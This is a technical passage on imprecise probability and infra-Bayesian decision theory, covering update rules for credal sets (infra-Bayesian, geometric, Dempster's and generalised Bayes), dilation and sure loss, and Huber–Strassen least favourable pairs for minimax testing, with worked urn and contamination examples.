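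The two values agree if changing y never reverses the ranking of any two possible x. The same x in each set A is then best for Murphy whatever y is, so knowing B in advance doesn't help him. For instance, the number of red balls has a lower expectation of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 under all four assumptions in the table. More generally, when a total reward is a sum of rewards from independent steps, its worst case doesn't depend on the order of the steps or on which of these notions of independence is used. The ranking condition fails for a match, because the better colour for the first ball is whichever colour the second ball has.

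### Chance and choice in programs

Computer scientists found the same dependence on order when they added coin tosses to programs with unspecified choices. A proof that such a program works must hold however a "demon" makes those choices. In *Unifying Probability with Nondeterminism*, Chen and Sanders compare two programs. In one, the demon sets x to 0 or 1 and a fair coin then sets y to 0 or 1. In the other, the coin sets y first. The guaranteed probability that x = y is 1/2 in the first program and 0 in the second. In ordinary programming, swapping two such assignments to different variables changes nothing.

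These programs put the choice and the coin toss in opposite orders, and x = y is the event F. Chen and Sanders attribute the difference to the demon's memory of earlier changes. They split the usual choice operator in two so that a program can specify how far back the demon can look, while keeping the standard behaviour available. One part combines two programs arbitrarily, without reacting to earlier coin tosses, and the other lets the demon react to everything since a given checkpoint.

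Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, start from the usual model, in which a program returns a convex set of distributions. Swapping two independent parts of such a program can change the result, so a diagram of how data flows between them doesn't determine it. They name each unspecified choice and keep track of the names when combining programs. They prove that this gives tighter bounds on the uncertainty than the usual model. In the example, a named choice that doesn't depend on the coin matches it with probability 1/2, whichever comes first.

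The right model depends on what the unknown choice x represents. If x is a fixed but unknown feature of the world, such as the composition of an urn, the coin can't influence it, and letting Murphy react to the coin is needlessly pessimistic. If x is the next move of an opponent who has seen the coin, the lower value is correct. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses usually allow for such an opponent, as in Kosoy's bandits, and the order of chance and choice is part of each hypothesis.

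## Updating on an observation

An agent with a single probability distribution updates on an observation by restricting the distribution to the outcomes that remain possible and rescaling it. An agent with a credal set can use several update rules, which can rank the same two bets differently. The infra-Bayesian rule takes an extra input, the off-event utility g, which gives a value to every outcome the observation rules out.

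### The update rule

Suppose an agent with infradistribution h observes that the outcome lies in an event Z. For a function f on Z, write f★g for the function that equals f on Z and g on the complement Zᶜ. The updated infradistribution is

h_Z(f) = [h(f★g) − h(0★g)] / [h(1★g) − h(0★g)].

The subtraction and division ensure that h_Z(0) = 0 and h_Z(1) = 1. The denominator is how much the worst-case value rises if the agent gets 1 instead of 0 throughout Z. For a single distribution P, the contribution of g cancels, the denominator is P(Z), and h_Z is the usual conditional expectation. For a credal set, g matters because it can affect which distribution is the worst case. If the denominator is 0, the update is undefined, just as Bayes' rule is undefined for an event of probability 0.

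In terms of a-measures, the update restricts m to Z, adds the integral of g over Zᶜ to b, then subtracts and divides as above. In the earlier example with the environments COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the 0.5 and 0.25 from the tails branch were such integrals.

Mixtures follow a version of Bayes' rule. If h is a mixture of hypotheses hᵢ with probabilities ζᵢ, then h_Z is a mixture of the updated hypotheses, with weights proportional to ζᵢ times the amount at stake in Z under hᵢ. The amount at stake takes the place of the likelihood, and a hypothesis under which nothing is at stake is left out of the mixture.

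### Keeping to a plan

The two choices in the Ellsberg urn differ only in what the bets pay if the ball is yellow. In the first choice, the bets on red and on black both pay $0 on yellow. In the second, the bets on "red or yellow" and on "black or yellow" both pay $100 on yellow. The maximin agent prefers red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second.

Suppose someone looks at the ball, announces that it isn't yellow, and lets the agent switch to the other bet. If the agent's new preferences depend only on the payoffs for red and black, it faces the same choice in both cases. It then abandons "black or yellow" if it favours red, or the bet on red if it favours black.

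An agent that conditions every distribution in its credal set on "not yellow" prefers red, whose lower probability is then 1/3, to black, whose lower probability is 0. If it holds the bet on "black or yellow", it therefore switches. Its overall plan then pays on red and on yellow, a bet whose lower expectation is $33.33, compared with $66.67 for keeping the original bet. Receiving free information and the chance to act on it thus halves the agent's guaranteed expectation.

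The infra-Bayesian update avoids this if g is the payoff that the agent's own plan gives outside Z. Since h_Z(f) is h(f★g) after a shift and a positive rescaling, the agent ranks payoffs on Z exactly as it ranked the corresponding complete plans before the observation. The update is then dynamically consistent, meaning that a plan that was best before the observation is still best after it.

The drawback is that the agent's preferences now depend on outcomes that can no longer occur, and it has to know what it would have done in those cases. Economists use the term consequentialism for the opposite requirement, that only payoffs on the observed event matter. In *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) keep consequentialism and evaluate random variables by backward induction. Their agents may care when uncertainty is resolved, even if the information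 doesn't affect any decision.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's update rules

The older infra-Bayesian posts presented the dynamically consistent update as one of the theory's main innovations. Kosoy has since said that an equivalent rule appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating ambiguous beliefs* (1993), which describes beliefs as orderings of acts rather than as a-measures or concave functionals. Kosoy considers the theory's main novelty to be that it combines imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory.

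*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) describes the 1993 paper in detail. Gilboa and Schmeidler fix an act g for the outcomes outside Z. After observing Z, the agent prefers f to f′ if it preferred f★g to f′★g beforehand. This is the ordering that h_Z gives, and each choice of g defines a different rule.

Gilboa and Schmeidler argue for setting g to the best possible prize instead of taking it from the agent's plan. The agent then assumes it would have received this prize if Z had not occurred, so learning Z is a disappointment, which in their view suits the pessimism of an agent averse to uncertainty. They show that for an agent whose preferences fit both the maximin theory and the Choquet theory, this rule is the same as updating by maximum likelihood, in which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave Z its highest probability and conditions those on Z.

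They also prove, as Wang (2003) describes the result, that if an agent ranks acts by Choquet integrals both before and after the update, the update rule must assign the unrealised event either the highest or the lowest possible payoff. With utilities between 0 and 1, this means g = 1 or g = 0.

### The geometric rule and Dempster's rule

Let h be the Choquet integral of a 2-monotone capacity ν, and let f take values between 0 and 1. The two posterior capacities follow directly from the upper level sets of f★g.

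If g = 0, no outcome outside Z belongs to an upper level set for any t > 0. The level set of f★g is therefore the part of Z where f ≥ t, and the amount at stake is ν(Z). So h_Z is the Choquet integral of the capacity

ν(A)/ν(Z) for A ⊆ Z.

This is the geometric rule, which requires ν(Z) > 0. Suppes and Zanotti proposed it in 1977 as an alternative to Dempster's rule.

If g = 1, every upper level set for t between 0 and 1 contains all of Zᶜ. Now h(0★g) = ν(Zᶜ) and h(1★g) = 1, so the posterior capacity is

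[ν(A∪Zᶜ) − ν(Zᶜ)] / [1 − ν(Zᶜ)] for A ⊆ Z.

This is Dempster's rule of conditioning, which requires ν(Zᶜ) < 1. The rule is simpler in terms of upper probabilities, where the posterior upper probability of A is ν̄(A)/ν̄(Z).

Both rules preserve 2-monotonicity. For the geometric rule, the inequality for two events inside Z is the original inequality divided by ν(Z). For Dempster's rule, adding Zᶜ to two events also adds it to their union and intersection, so the inequality for ν still applies, and subtracting ν(Zᶜ) from each of the four terms doesn't affect it. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) proves the same for the inequalities with any number of events, so both rules also turn belief functions into belief functions. The geometric rule keeps only the focal sets inside Z, while Dempster's rule replaces each focal set with its intersection with Z and drops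 the empty ones.

The calculation also works if g is 1 on part of Zᶜ and 0 on the rest. If T is the part where g = 1, the posterior capacity is

[ν(A∪T) − ν(T)] / [ν(Z∪T) − ν(T)],

and it is 2-monotone for the same reason. An agent whose plan would have won everything or nothing outside Z therefore keeps a Choquet belief.

If Z has a precise probability, meaning ν(Z) + ν(Zᶜ) = 1, the choice of g does not affect the update. Applying 2-monotonicity first to A and Z, and then to A∪Z and Zᶜ, gives ν(A) ≤ ν(A∩Z) + ν(A∩Zᶜ). Superadditivity gives the reverse inequality, so ν(A) = ν(A∩Z) + ν(A∩Zᶜ). The contribution of g then cancels, as it does for a single distribution.

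Augustin and Schollmeyer characterise both rules by which distributions in the core they condition. Since A and Z form a chain, some distribution in the core gives both events their lower probabilities, and conditioning it on Z gives A the probability ν(A)/ν(Z). The geometric rule therefore gives the lowest conditional probability of A among the distributions that give Z its lowest probability. Dempster's rule gives the lowest among those that give Z its highest probability, so it coincides with the maximum likelihood update. Augustin and Schollmeyer call Dempster's rule optimistic because it keeps only the distributions that fit the observation best, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler call it pessimistic because it treats the observation as bad news.

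### The urn after learning that the ball isn't yellow

In the Ellsberg urn, Z is {red, black}, with lower probability 1/3 and upper probability 1. Suppose g has a constant value c between 0 and 1 on yellow. Murphy decides how to divide the probability of 2/3 between black and yellow and puts all of it on whichever is worth less, so

h(f★g) = ⅓·f(red) + ⅔·min(f(black), c).

The amount at stake is (1 + 2c)/3 and h(0★g) is 0, so the updated value of f is

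[f(red) + 2·min(f(black), c)] / (1 + 2c).

| Value of yellow | Updated value of f | Bet of 1 on red | Bet of 1 on black | Bet of ½ on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (geometric rule) | f(red) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½·f(red) + min(f(black), ½) | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 (Dempster's rule) | ⅓·f(red) + ⅔·f(black) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The geometric rule makes red certain, and Dempster's rule gives red probability 1/3 and black probability 2/3. Certainty of red would be absurd as a judgement about the ball's colour, because the ball could still be black. But the posterior also has to preserve the plan made before the draw, which was to bet on red if yellow had value 0 and on black if yellow had value 1, as in the second Ellsberg choice.

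At c = ½, a bet of 1 on black has the same value as a bet of ½, because Murphy can respond to any payoff above ½ by moving the probability to yellow, which is worth only ½. Every Choquet integral doubles when the payoffs double, so no capacity represents this posterior, even for utilities between 0 and 1. One of the posterior's two minimal a-measures has λ = 3/2 and b = 0, and the other has λ = ½ and b = ½, so it isn't crisp and doesn't belong to any of the other special kinds of infradistribution.

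### Payoffs outside the unit interval

The geometric rule and Dempster's rule give Choquet integrals only for functions with values between 0 and 1. On all bounded functions, the posteriors are usually not crisp.

With g = 0, updating the credal set gives a-measures with b = 0 and masses P(Z)/ν(Z), so the posterior is homogeneous. In the urn these masses run from 1 to 3. Murphy lowers the value of a positive f by making Z improbable, which gives mass 1, and that of a negative f by making Z probable. A guaranteed payoff of −1 therefore has the value −ν̄(Z)/ν(Z), which is −3 in the urn.

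With g = 1, the a-measures satisfy λ + b = 1, so the posterior is cohomogeneous. A guaranteed payoff of 2 has the value 1 + ν(Z)/ν̄(Z), or 4/3 in the urn example, because Murphy makes Z as improbable as he can when the payoff is above 1. Both posteriors are crisp on all bounded functions if Z has a precise probability.

For other credal sets, the update may not be crisp even when f has values between 0 and 1. In the fair game with an unknown chance of a draw, the distributions on lose, draw and win are (s, 1 − 2s, s) with s between 0 and 1/2. Suppose the player learns that the result wasn't a win. Checking the two endpoints gives

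- min(f(lose), 2·f(draw)) for g = 0
- min(f(draw), ½·f(lose) + ½) for g = 1.

These are the homogeneous and cohomogeneous examples in the table of special kinds, with the outcomes renamed. Maximum likelihood would keep only the distribution with s = 0 and make a draw certain, but the update with g = 1 gives a bet on a draw the value ½. So the agreement between the two rules depends on the belief being a Choquet integral.

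### Evaluation without a posterior

After updating, an agent can keep the original capacity ν, form the function f★g and compute its Choquet integral by sorting, so it doesn't need a capacity for its updated belief. This works for every g because f★g is an ordinary function on the original outcomes and h hasn't changed.

For example, take the bet of 1 on black with g = ½ on yellow. The glued function is 1 on black, ½ on yellow and 0 on red. Adding the outcomes in this order gives the increments 0, 2/3 and 1/3, so the Choquet integral is

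1×0 + ½×⅔ + 0×⅓ = 1/3.

Dividing by the amount at stake, 2/3, gives ½, the value in the table. If the agent only has to choose between acts, it can skip the division and compare the integrals.

If the agent observes Z and then a smaller event Z′, the two updates are equivalent to a single update on Z′ with a combined g. This g equals the first off-event utility outside Z and the second on the outcomes in Z but outside Z′. After any number of observations, the agent needs only ν, the set of remaining outcomes and one value for each outcome it has ruled out.

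Noisy observations have a similar formula. If outcome x produces the observation with probability L(x), the function to evaluate is

L·f + (1 − L)·g,

where g now gives the value of each outcome in the case where the observation doesn't appear. The posterior may then leave the Choquet class even for g = 0. Suppose we know nothing about whether a machine is faulty, and a warning light comes on with probability 1 if it is and probability ½ if it isn't. After the light comes on, the updated value for non-negative f is

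min(2·f(faulty), f(sound)).

A certain ½ is worth ½, and an extra ½ on "sound" is worth 0 on its own, but the act that combines them, paying ½ if the machine is faulty and 1 if it is sound, is worth 1. The posterior therefore isn't crisp. As with multi-stage products, this happens because a precise chance that is neither 0 nor 1 follows an imprecise first stage. The agent can still sort the values of L·f under the original capacity.

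A belief about long histories may be outside the Choquet class before any observation. If each step is a Choquet integral, the agent can put the off-event values into the payoff function and work backwards through the steps as before.

### Conditioning every distribution

The generalised Bayes rule conditions every distribution in the credal set on Z and takes the lowest result. If some distributions give Z probability 0, it leaves them out. For a 2-monotone capacity and an event A ⊆ Z, there is a closed formula:

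ν_B(A) = ν(A) / [ν(A) + 1 − ν(A∪Zᶜ)].

To see why, note that P(A)/P(Z) is lowest when P(A) is as small as possible and P(Z∖A) is as large as possible. P(Z∖A) is largest when P(A∪Zᶜ) is smallest, since the two events are complements. The events A and A∪Zᶜ form a chain, so a single distribution in the core satisfies both conditions.

If t is the probability of drawing black from the urn, then the probability of red given "not yellow" is (1/3)/(1/3 + t), which falls from 1 at t = 0 to 1/3 at t = 2/3. Substituting ν(red) = 1/3 and ν({red, yellow}) = 1/3 into the formula gives the same lower probability, 1/3. The lower probability of black given the same observation is 0.

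Several people proved that this rule preserves monotonicity. Gong and Meng credit Wasserman and Kadane with a proof for 2-monotone capacities, and Fagin and Halpern with one for belief functions. Pires also cites Walley for the first result and Jaffray for the second. Wagner (1992), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, describes a more general theorem by Sundberg and Wagner that, for every r ≥ 2, if ν satisfies the inequality for r events, so does ν_B.

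The lower probability under this rule never exceeds the one under the geometric rule or Dempster's rule, because it is a minimum over a larger set of distributions. Wagner therefore calls this rule the most conservative of the three, and notes that criteria for choosing among them still had to be worked out. A maximin agent that wants to keep to its plans can choose by the off-event utility, using the geometric rule if its plan would have earned the worst payoff outside Z and Dempster's rule if it would have earned the best.

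Pires derives the generalised Bayes rule from a different consistency requirement. Suppose the agent is indifferent between an act f and a constant payoff y after observing Z. Then, before the observation, it should be indifferent between y and the act that gives f on Z and y outside Z. If the agent is a maximin agent both before and after the observation, and every distribution in its set gives Z positive probability, this requirement holds exactly when the agent conditions every distribution on Z. Pires prefers the rule for a cautious agent, who rejects a distribution only when sure it is wrong, but accepts that the agent may keep using distributions under which the observation was very improbable.

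In the notation for infra-Bayesian updates, the condition says that the conditional lower expectation y solves

h(f★y) = y.

So the rule is also a glued-function calculation, but the value outside Z depends on f. In the urn, y is 1/3 for the bet on red and 0 for the bet on black. The agent abandoned "black or yellow" earlier because it compared acts with different values outside the event. The infra-Bayesian rule uses the same g for every act it compares.

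### A posterior set smaller than its core

Pires cites a result by Jaffray (1992) that limits the use of the formula for ν_B. Even if the original credal set is the core of a belief function, the posterior lower probability ν_B generally doesn't determine the set of conditioned distributions. That set can be smaller than the core of ν_B, and then sorting with ν_B gives a lower expectation that is too low.

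The fair game provides a small example if it can also be cancelled. Suppose a loss and a win each have probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/2 is divided in an unknown way between a draw and a cancellation. This is a belief function on four outcomes. Let t be the probability of a draw. Given that the game takes place, a loss and a win each have probability

(1/4)/(1/2 + t),

which runs from 1/4 to 1/2. The posterior set therefore contains the distributions (s, 1 − 2s, s) on lose, draw and win with s between 1/4 and 1/2, which is half of the segment from the original fair game.

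With payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, every distribution in this set has an expected value of 1. But the posterior lower probability is 1/2 for "draw or win" and 1/4 for "win", so the Choquet integral is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The lower probability is a belief function, as the theorem requires, and the formula is correct for every event. Sorting still fails because "win" is least probable when the undecided 1/2 goes to the draw, while "draw or win" is least probable when it goes to the cancellation.

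The geometric rule and Dempster's rule don't have this problem. Each rule conditions only distributions that assign the same probability to Z, and one of these distributions minimises the probabilities of all the level sets of f at once. The conditioned distributions therefore form the whole core of the posterior capacity.

The generalised Bayes rule avoids the problem because its equation for y uses the original capacity. In the example, giving a cancellation the value 1 makes the expected value 1 for every t, so y = 1 solves the equation. In general, h(f★y) − y never increases as y grows, so one can try a value of y, sort the values of f★y to compute the difference, then raise y if the difference is positive or lower it if negative.

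### Dilation and sure loss

Gong and Meng examine three effects that can't occur with a single distribution. Each describes how the interval between the lower and upper probabilities of an event A changes when the agent learns the answer to a question. In dilation, the interval widens whatever the answer is, and in contraction it always narrows. In sure loss, the posterior interval lies above the prior one for every answer, or below it for every answer.

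One example, due to Andrew Gelman, combines a fair coin flip with a fight between the greatest boxer and the greatest wrestler. We know nothing about who will win or how the fight is related to the coin. A witness then reports whether the results match, meaning heads and a win for the boxer, or tails and a win for the wrestler.

Heads has probability exactly 1/2 before the witness's report. Whichever report the witness gives, the generalised Bayes rule widens this to the interval [0, 1]. Dempster's rule keeps heads at 1/2 after either report, but narrows the boxer's chance of winning from [0, 1] to exactly 1/2. The geometric rule doesn't apply because the lower probability of each report is 0.

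Dilation can cost a maximin agent money. A $100 bet on heads has a lower expectation of $50 before the report and, if the agent conditions every distribution, $0 after it. The agent would then sell the bet for $1, and could have predicted this before hearing the witness. In an infra-Bayesian update, g includes the $100 that the bet pays on heads if the witness gives the other report. If the report is a match, keeping the bet has a glued value of $50. Selling it after a match but keeping it otherwise is worth only $0.50, because Murphy can make the results match on heads and differ on tails. The agent therefore keeps the bet.

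The three prisoners problem shows how sure loss can arise. One of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, will receive parole, each with probability 1/3. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard answers truthfully. If A is the one to be paroled, the guard can name either B or C, and we know nothing about how he chooses. Gong and Meng compare the resulting probabilities that A will live:

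| Rule | After "B will be executed" | After "C will be executed" |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric rule | 0 | 0 |
| Generalised Bayes rule | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |

Under Dempster's rule, A becomes more hopeful whichever name the guard gives. When A hears B's name, using the rule is equivalent to assuming that the guard always names B when he has a choice. When A hears C's name, it is equivalent to assuming that the guard always names C, which contradicts the first assumption. The geometric rule corresponds to the opposite assumption in each case, so A loses all hope whichever name he hears. The generalised Bayes rule includes both extremes in each case, so it dilates.

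A bettor can exploit someone who uses Dempster's rule. Before the guard speaks, A has probability 2/3 of being executed, so A would pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if A is executed. After the guard speaks, Dempster's rule gives A probability 1/2 of living, so A would pay 0.45 for a ticket that returns 1 if A lives. Together the tickets cost 1.05 and return exactly 1, so A loses 0.05 in either case.

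An infra-Bayesian agent that planned to refuse the second ticket after either answer would still refuse it after hearing the answer. Holding only the first ticket has an expected profit of 2/3 − 0.60 ≈ 0.067. If A buys the second ticket when the guard names B, but would have refused it after the other answer, the worst case is that the guard never names B when he has a choice. The second ticket then costs A 0.45 with probability 1/3 and never pays, which lowers the expected profit to about −0.083. Dempster's rule goes wrong because it sets g = 1 after both answers, although A has no plan that earns the best payoff after both.

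Gong and Meng conclude that no automatic rule can resolve the ambiguity in such a model, so choosing a rule means making a judgement about the missing information. They think that if lower probabilities are betting prices, sure loss is unacceptable but dilation does little harm, since a wider interval only keeps someone out of a bet. If the interval is instead an estimate of an unknown probability, dilation is more troubling than sure loss.

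Wheeler (2021), in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, replies that the theory of coherent lower expectations already excludes sure loss, and so rules out Dempster's rule and the geometric rule except in special cases where they are harmless. That leaves dilation, which Wheeler attributes to treating two events as independent when the credal set doesn't make them so. In the fight example, some distributions make heads more probable when the results match, and others make it less probable.

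Wheeler would keep the generalised Bayes rule and choose one of the decision rules with which free information never makes the agent worse off in expectation. Maximin isn't one of them, as the urn and the fight both show. Infra-Bayesianism instead keeps maximin and changes the update.

Augustin and Schollmeyer see the choice between the generalised Bayes rule and Dempster's rule as a choice between focusing and revision. The generalised Bayes rule focuses: it applies general knowledge, unchanged, to the case at hand. Someone who starts from complete ignorance therefore learns nothing from it, however strong the evidence. Dempster's rule revises the credal set by discarding distributions, but it relies on a single extreme value of P(Z), which they compare to overfitting.

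They suggest a compromise that Cattaneo had introduced earlier. The agent conditions only the distributions with P(Z) ≥ α·ν̄(Z), for some α between 0 and 1, and discards the rest. At α = 0 this is the generalised Bayes rule, and at α = 1 it is Dempster's rule. In the urn example with α = 1/2, the agent keeps only the distributions that give "not yellow" a probability of at least 1/2, and therefore black at least 1/6, so the posterior interval for red is [1/3, 2/3]. For α > 0 the agent can learn even when it starts in complete ignorance, but the rule is no longer coherent in Walley's sense.

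## Testing one credal set against another

An agent with several hypotheses needs a way to discard those that the data contradict. If each hypothesis is a single distribution, the agent can compare the probabilities that each gives to the observations. A credal set gives the observations a range of probabilities, so two credal sets have no obvious likelihood ratio. Statisticians faced this problem in the 1960s in robust statistics, when they studied hypotheses that allow a small share of the data to be corrupt. If both credal sets are cores of 2-monotone capacities, the agent can pick one distribution from each and run the ordinary likelihood ratio test between them.

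### The hardest pair to tell apart

Let K₀ and K₁ be credal sets with no common member. A test rejects K₀ with probability φ(x) when the outcome is x. It errs if it rejects K₀ when K₀ contains the true distribution, or keeps K₀ when K₁ contains it. The test's level is the largest probability of the first error, which is the upper expectation of φ over K₀. Its guaranteed power is the smallest probability of rejecting K₀ over all members of K₁, which is the lower expectation of φ over K₁. A minimax test at level α has the greatest guaranteed power among all tests with level at most α.

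If K₀ contains only Q₀ and K₁ only Q₁, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best test. This test rejects Q₀ when the likelihood ratio π(x) = Q₁(x)/Q₀(x) is above a threshold, and randomises at the threshold to make the level exactly α.

For larger sets, a pair with Q₀ in K₀ and Q₁ in K₁ is least favourable if, for every t,

P(π > t) ≤ Q₀(π > t) for every P in K₀, and
Q(π > t) ≥ Q₁(π > t) for every Q in K₁.

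So Q₀ makes high ratios as probable as K₀ allows, and Q₁ makes them as improbable as K₁ allows.

The Neyman–Pearson test between Q₀ and Q₁ is then minimax for the whole sets. Its test function φ is nondecreasing in π, so its expected value over K₀ is highest at Q₀, where it is α, and its expected value over K₁ is lowest at Q₁. Any other test with level at most α on K₀ also has level at most α at Q₀. By the lemma it has no more power at Q₁, so its lowest power over K₁ cannot be higher. Augustin (1999), in *Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability by Globally Least Favorable Pairs*, compares this to convincing the hardliners of two parties, after which the other members are easy to convince. The same pair (Q₀, Q₁) works for every α.

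### Ten per cent contamination

Let P₀ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and P₁ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) on the outcomes a, b and c, and let K₀ and K₁ be their contamination sets with ε = 0.1. In each set, Murphy chooses where to put a tenth of the probability. To make the two sets as hard as possible to tell apart, he puts it on c under K₀, because c most favours P₁ over P₀, and on a under K₁, because a most favours P₀ over P₁.

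| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| P₁ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| P₁/P₀ | 0.17 | 1 | 6 |
| Q₀ | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Q₁ | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Q₁/Q₀ | 0.35 | 1 | 2.84 |

To confirm that the pair is least favourable, we only need to check the upper level sets of the ratio, {c} and {b, c}. Q₀ attains their upper probabilities over K₀, which are 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 for {c} and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46 for {b, c}. Q₁ attains their lower probabilities over K₁, which are 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for {c} and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for {b, c}.

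The new ratio is the old one clipped to the range from 0.35 to 2.84. Peter Huber found this form in 1965. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, give the equations for the two limits. The upper limit c″ solves

(1 − ε)·[P₀(P₁/P₀ < c″) + P₁(P₁/P₀ ≥ c″)/c″] = 1.

Here the equation is 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.6/c″) = 1, so c″ = 0.54/0.19 ≈ 2.84. A similar equation gives the lower limit, 0.19/0.54 ≈ 0.35. Clipping matters most over many observations, because without it a single corrupt observation with a ratio near 0 or infinity can outweigh all the others.

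With one observation, the ordinary level-0.05 test between P₀ and P₁ rejects with probability 0.5 when the observation is c. Contamination can raise its false rejection rate to 0.095. The minimax test rejects after c with probability 0.05/0.19 ≈ 0.26, which keeps the level at 0.05 and guarantees a power of about 0.14.

Total-variation balls of radius 0.1 around P₀ and P₁ are larger than the contamination sets, and their least favourable pair is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The likelihood ratio of this pair lies between 0.4 and 2.5.

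### The Huber–Strassen theorem

In both examples a least favourable pair exists because the lower probabilities are 2-monotone. Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, proved this in general. Their theorem concerns Polish spaces, which are separable spaces whose topology comes from a complete metric. Bednarski (1981), in *On Solutions of Minimax Test Problems for Special Capacities*, lists the conditions that the upper probability v of each credal set must satisfy:

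1. v(∅) = 0, v(X) = 1, and v never decreases when an event grows.
2. If events A₁ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ … have union A, then v(Aₙ) → v(A).
3. If closed sets F₁ ⊇ F₂ ⊇ … have intersection F, then v(Fₙ) → v(F).
4. v is 2-alternating.

If K₀ consists of all the distributions below one such upper probability, and K₁ of all those below another, then a least favourable pair exists, and the likelihood-ratio test between its members is minimax at every level. On a finite set, the second and third conditions always hold.

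On the real line, contamination sets violate the third condition. The half-lines [n, ∞) shrink to the empty set, but their upper probability never drops below ε, because the contamination can lie arbitrarily far out. Crisp infradistributions satisfy the condition because the compactness condition in their definition makes the credal set compact. Distributions in the set that nearly attain v(Fₙ) then have a limit point P in the set, and P(F) is at least the limit of v(Fₙ). The second condition holds for the upper probability of any credal set. For a crisp infradistribution on a Polish space, the only remaining requirement is therefore that it be the Choquet integral of a 2-monotone capacity, with the whole core as its credal set.

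Bednarski extended the theorem to the real line for upper probabilities of the form f(P₀(A)), with f concave, which are the duals of the convex distortions described earlier. His proof requires f(t) = 1 for some t < 1, so it covers total-variation balls but not pure contamination, which Huber and Helmut Rieder had solved directly. Under mild conditions Bednarski's likelihood ratio is a non-decreasing function of P₁/P₀, usually after clipping, so clipping also occurs outside the contamination model. According to Augustin, Andreas Buja later showed that all such distortions on Polish spaces satisfy the third condition after a suitable change of topology.

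### Building the pair from level sets

The proof first finds the best rejection regions and then builds distributions to match them. Bronevich (2011), in *The Description of Least Favorable Pairs in Huber-Strassen Theory, Finite Case*, works this out for finite sets. Write ν̄₀ for the upper probability of K₀ and ν₁ for the lower probability of K₁. For each t > 0, look for the event A that minimises

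w_t(A) = t·ν̄₀(A) + 1 − ν₁(A).

This is the worst-case probability of a false rejection, weighted by t, plus the worst-case probability of wrongly keeping K₀.

Because ν̄₀ is 2-alternating and ν₁ is 2-monotone, w_t(A∪B) + w_t(A∩B) ≤ w_t(A) + w_t(B). The union and intersection of two minimisers are therefore minimisers too, and one can choose regions that only grow as t falls. This gives a chain

∅ = B₀ ⊂ B₁ ⊂ … ⊂ B_m = X.

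Let Lₖ be the layer that Bₖ adds to Bₖ₋₁, and let tₖ be the weight at which Bₖ₋₁ and Bₖ are equally good. Then

ν₁(Bₖ) − ν₁(Bₖ₋₁) = tₖ·[ν̄₀(Bₖ) − ν̄₀(Bₖ₋₁)].

For any part S of the layer, Bₖ₋₁∪S is no better than Bₖ₋₁ at this weight, so

ν₁(Bₖ₋₁∪S) − ν₁(Bₖ₋₁) ≤ tₖ·[ν̄₀(Bₖ₋₁∪S) − ν̄₀(Bₖ₋₁)].

Layers to which ν̄₀ or ν₁ adds nothing must be handled separately, which is easy. On each remaining layer, dividing the inequality by the equation shows that a 2-monotone capacity lies below a 2-alternating one. A known sandwich theorem then gives a probability distribution Rₖ between them.

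Let Q₀ give the layer probability ν̄₀(Bₖ) − ν̄₀(Bₖ₋₁), let Q₁ give it ν₁(Bₖ) − ν₁(Bₖ₋₁), and let both distribute that probability within the layer according to Rₖ. The likelihood ratio is then tₖ throughout the layer. Its upper level sets are the regions Bₖ, and on each of them Q₀ attains the upper probability ν̄₀(Bₖ) and Q₁ attains the lower probability ν₁(Bₖ). Q₀ and Q₁ also lie in their respective credal sets. Adding an event to a larger event increases ν̄₀ by at most as much as adding it to a smaller one, so summing over the layers gives Q₀(E) ≤ ν̄₀(E) for every E, as in the proof about sorting. The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives Q₁(E) ≥ ν₁(E).

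Bronevich turns the proof into an algorithm. Starting from the empty set, it repeatedly moves from Bₖ₋₁ to the larger event B with the smallest value of

[ν̄₀(B) − ν̄₀(Bₖ₋₁)] / [ν₁(B) − ν₁(Bₖ₋₁)].

If several events tie, the procedure takes the one with the largest ν₁, and if they still tie, the one with the fewest outcomes. In the first step of the contamination example, the ratio is 0.19/0.54 for {c}, 0.46/0.81 for {b, c}, 1 for the whole set and more than 1 for every other event, so the procedure chooses {c}. It then adds b, with ratio 0.27/0.27, and finally a, with ratio 0.54/0.19. The reciprocals are the likelihood ratios, which are 2.84 for c, 1 for b and 0.35 for a.

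The likelihood ratio of two capacities is unique, but the least favourable pair may not be. In an example of Bronevich's with four outcomes, the last layer contains x₂ and x₄, with likelihood ratio 3/7. Q₀ can give x₂ any probability from 0 to 0.15, provided Q₁ gives it 3/7 as much. If both give it 0, the pair is still least favourable, but Q₁/Q₀ is undefined at x₂, so a tester who sees x₂ has to use the ratio of the capacities instead.

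Bronevich also proves a finite version of another theorem by Huber and Strassen. Measure how alike two distributions are by

Σ Φ(P₀(x)/(P₀(x) + P₁(x)))·(P₀(x) + P₁(x)),

where P₀ and P₁ now stand for any members of K₀ and K₁ and Φ is a smooth, strictly convex function. For 2-monotone sets, the pairs that minimise this sum are exactly the least favourable ones, whichever Φ one uses. One convex optimisation problem is therefore enough to find a pair. The pair also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P₁‖P₀). If K₀ contains only the uniform distribution, this means that Q₁ has the greatest entropy in K₁, and Bronevich's algorithm becomes one that other researchers had already developed for maximising entropy.

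### Pairs without 2-monotonicity

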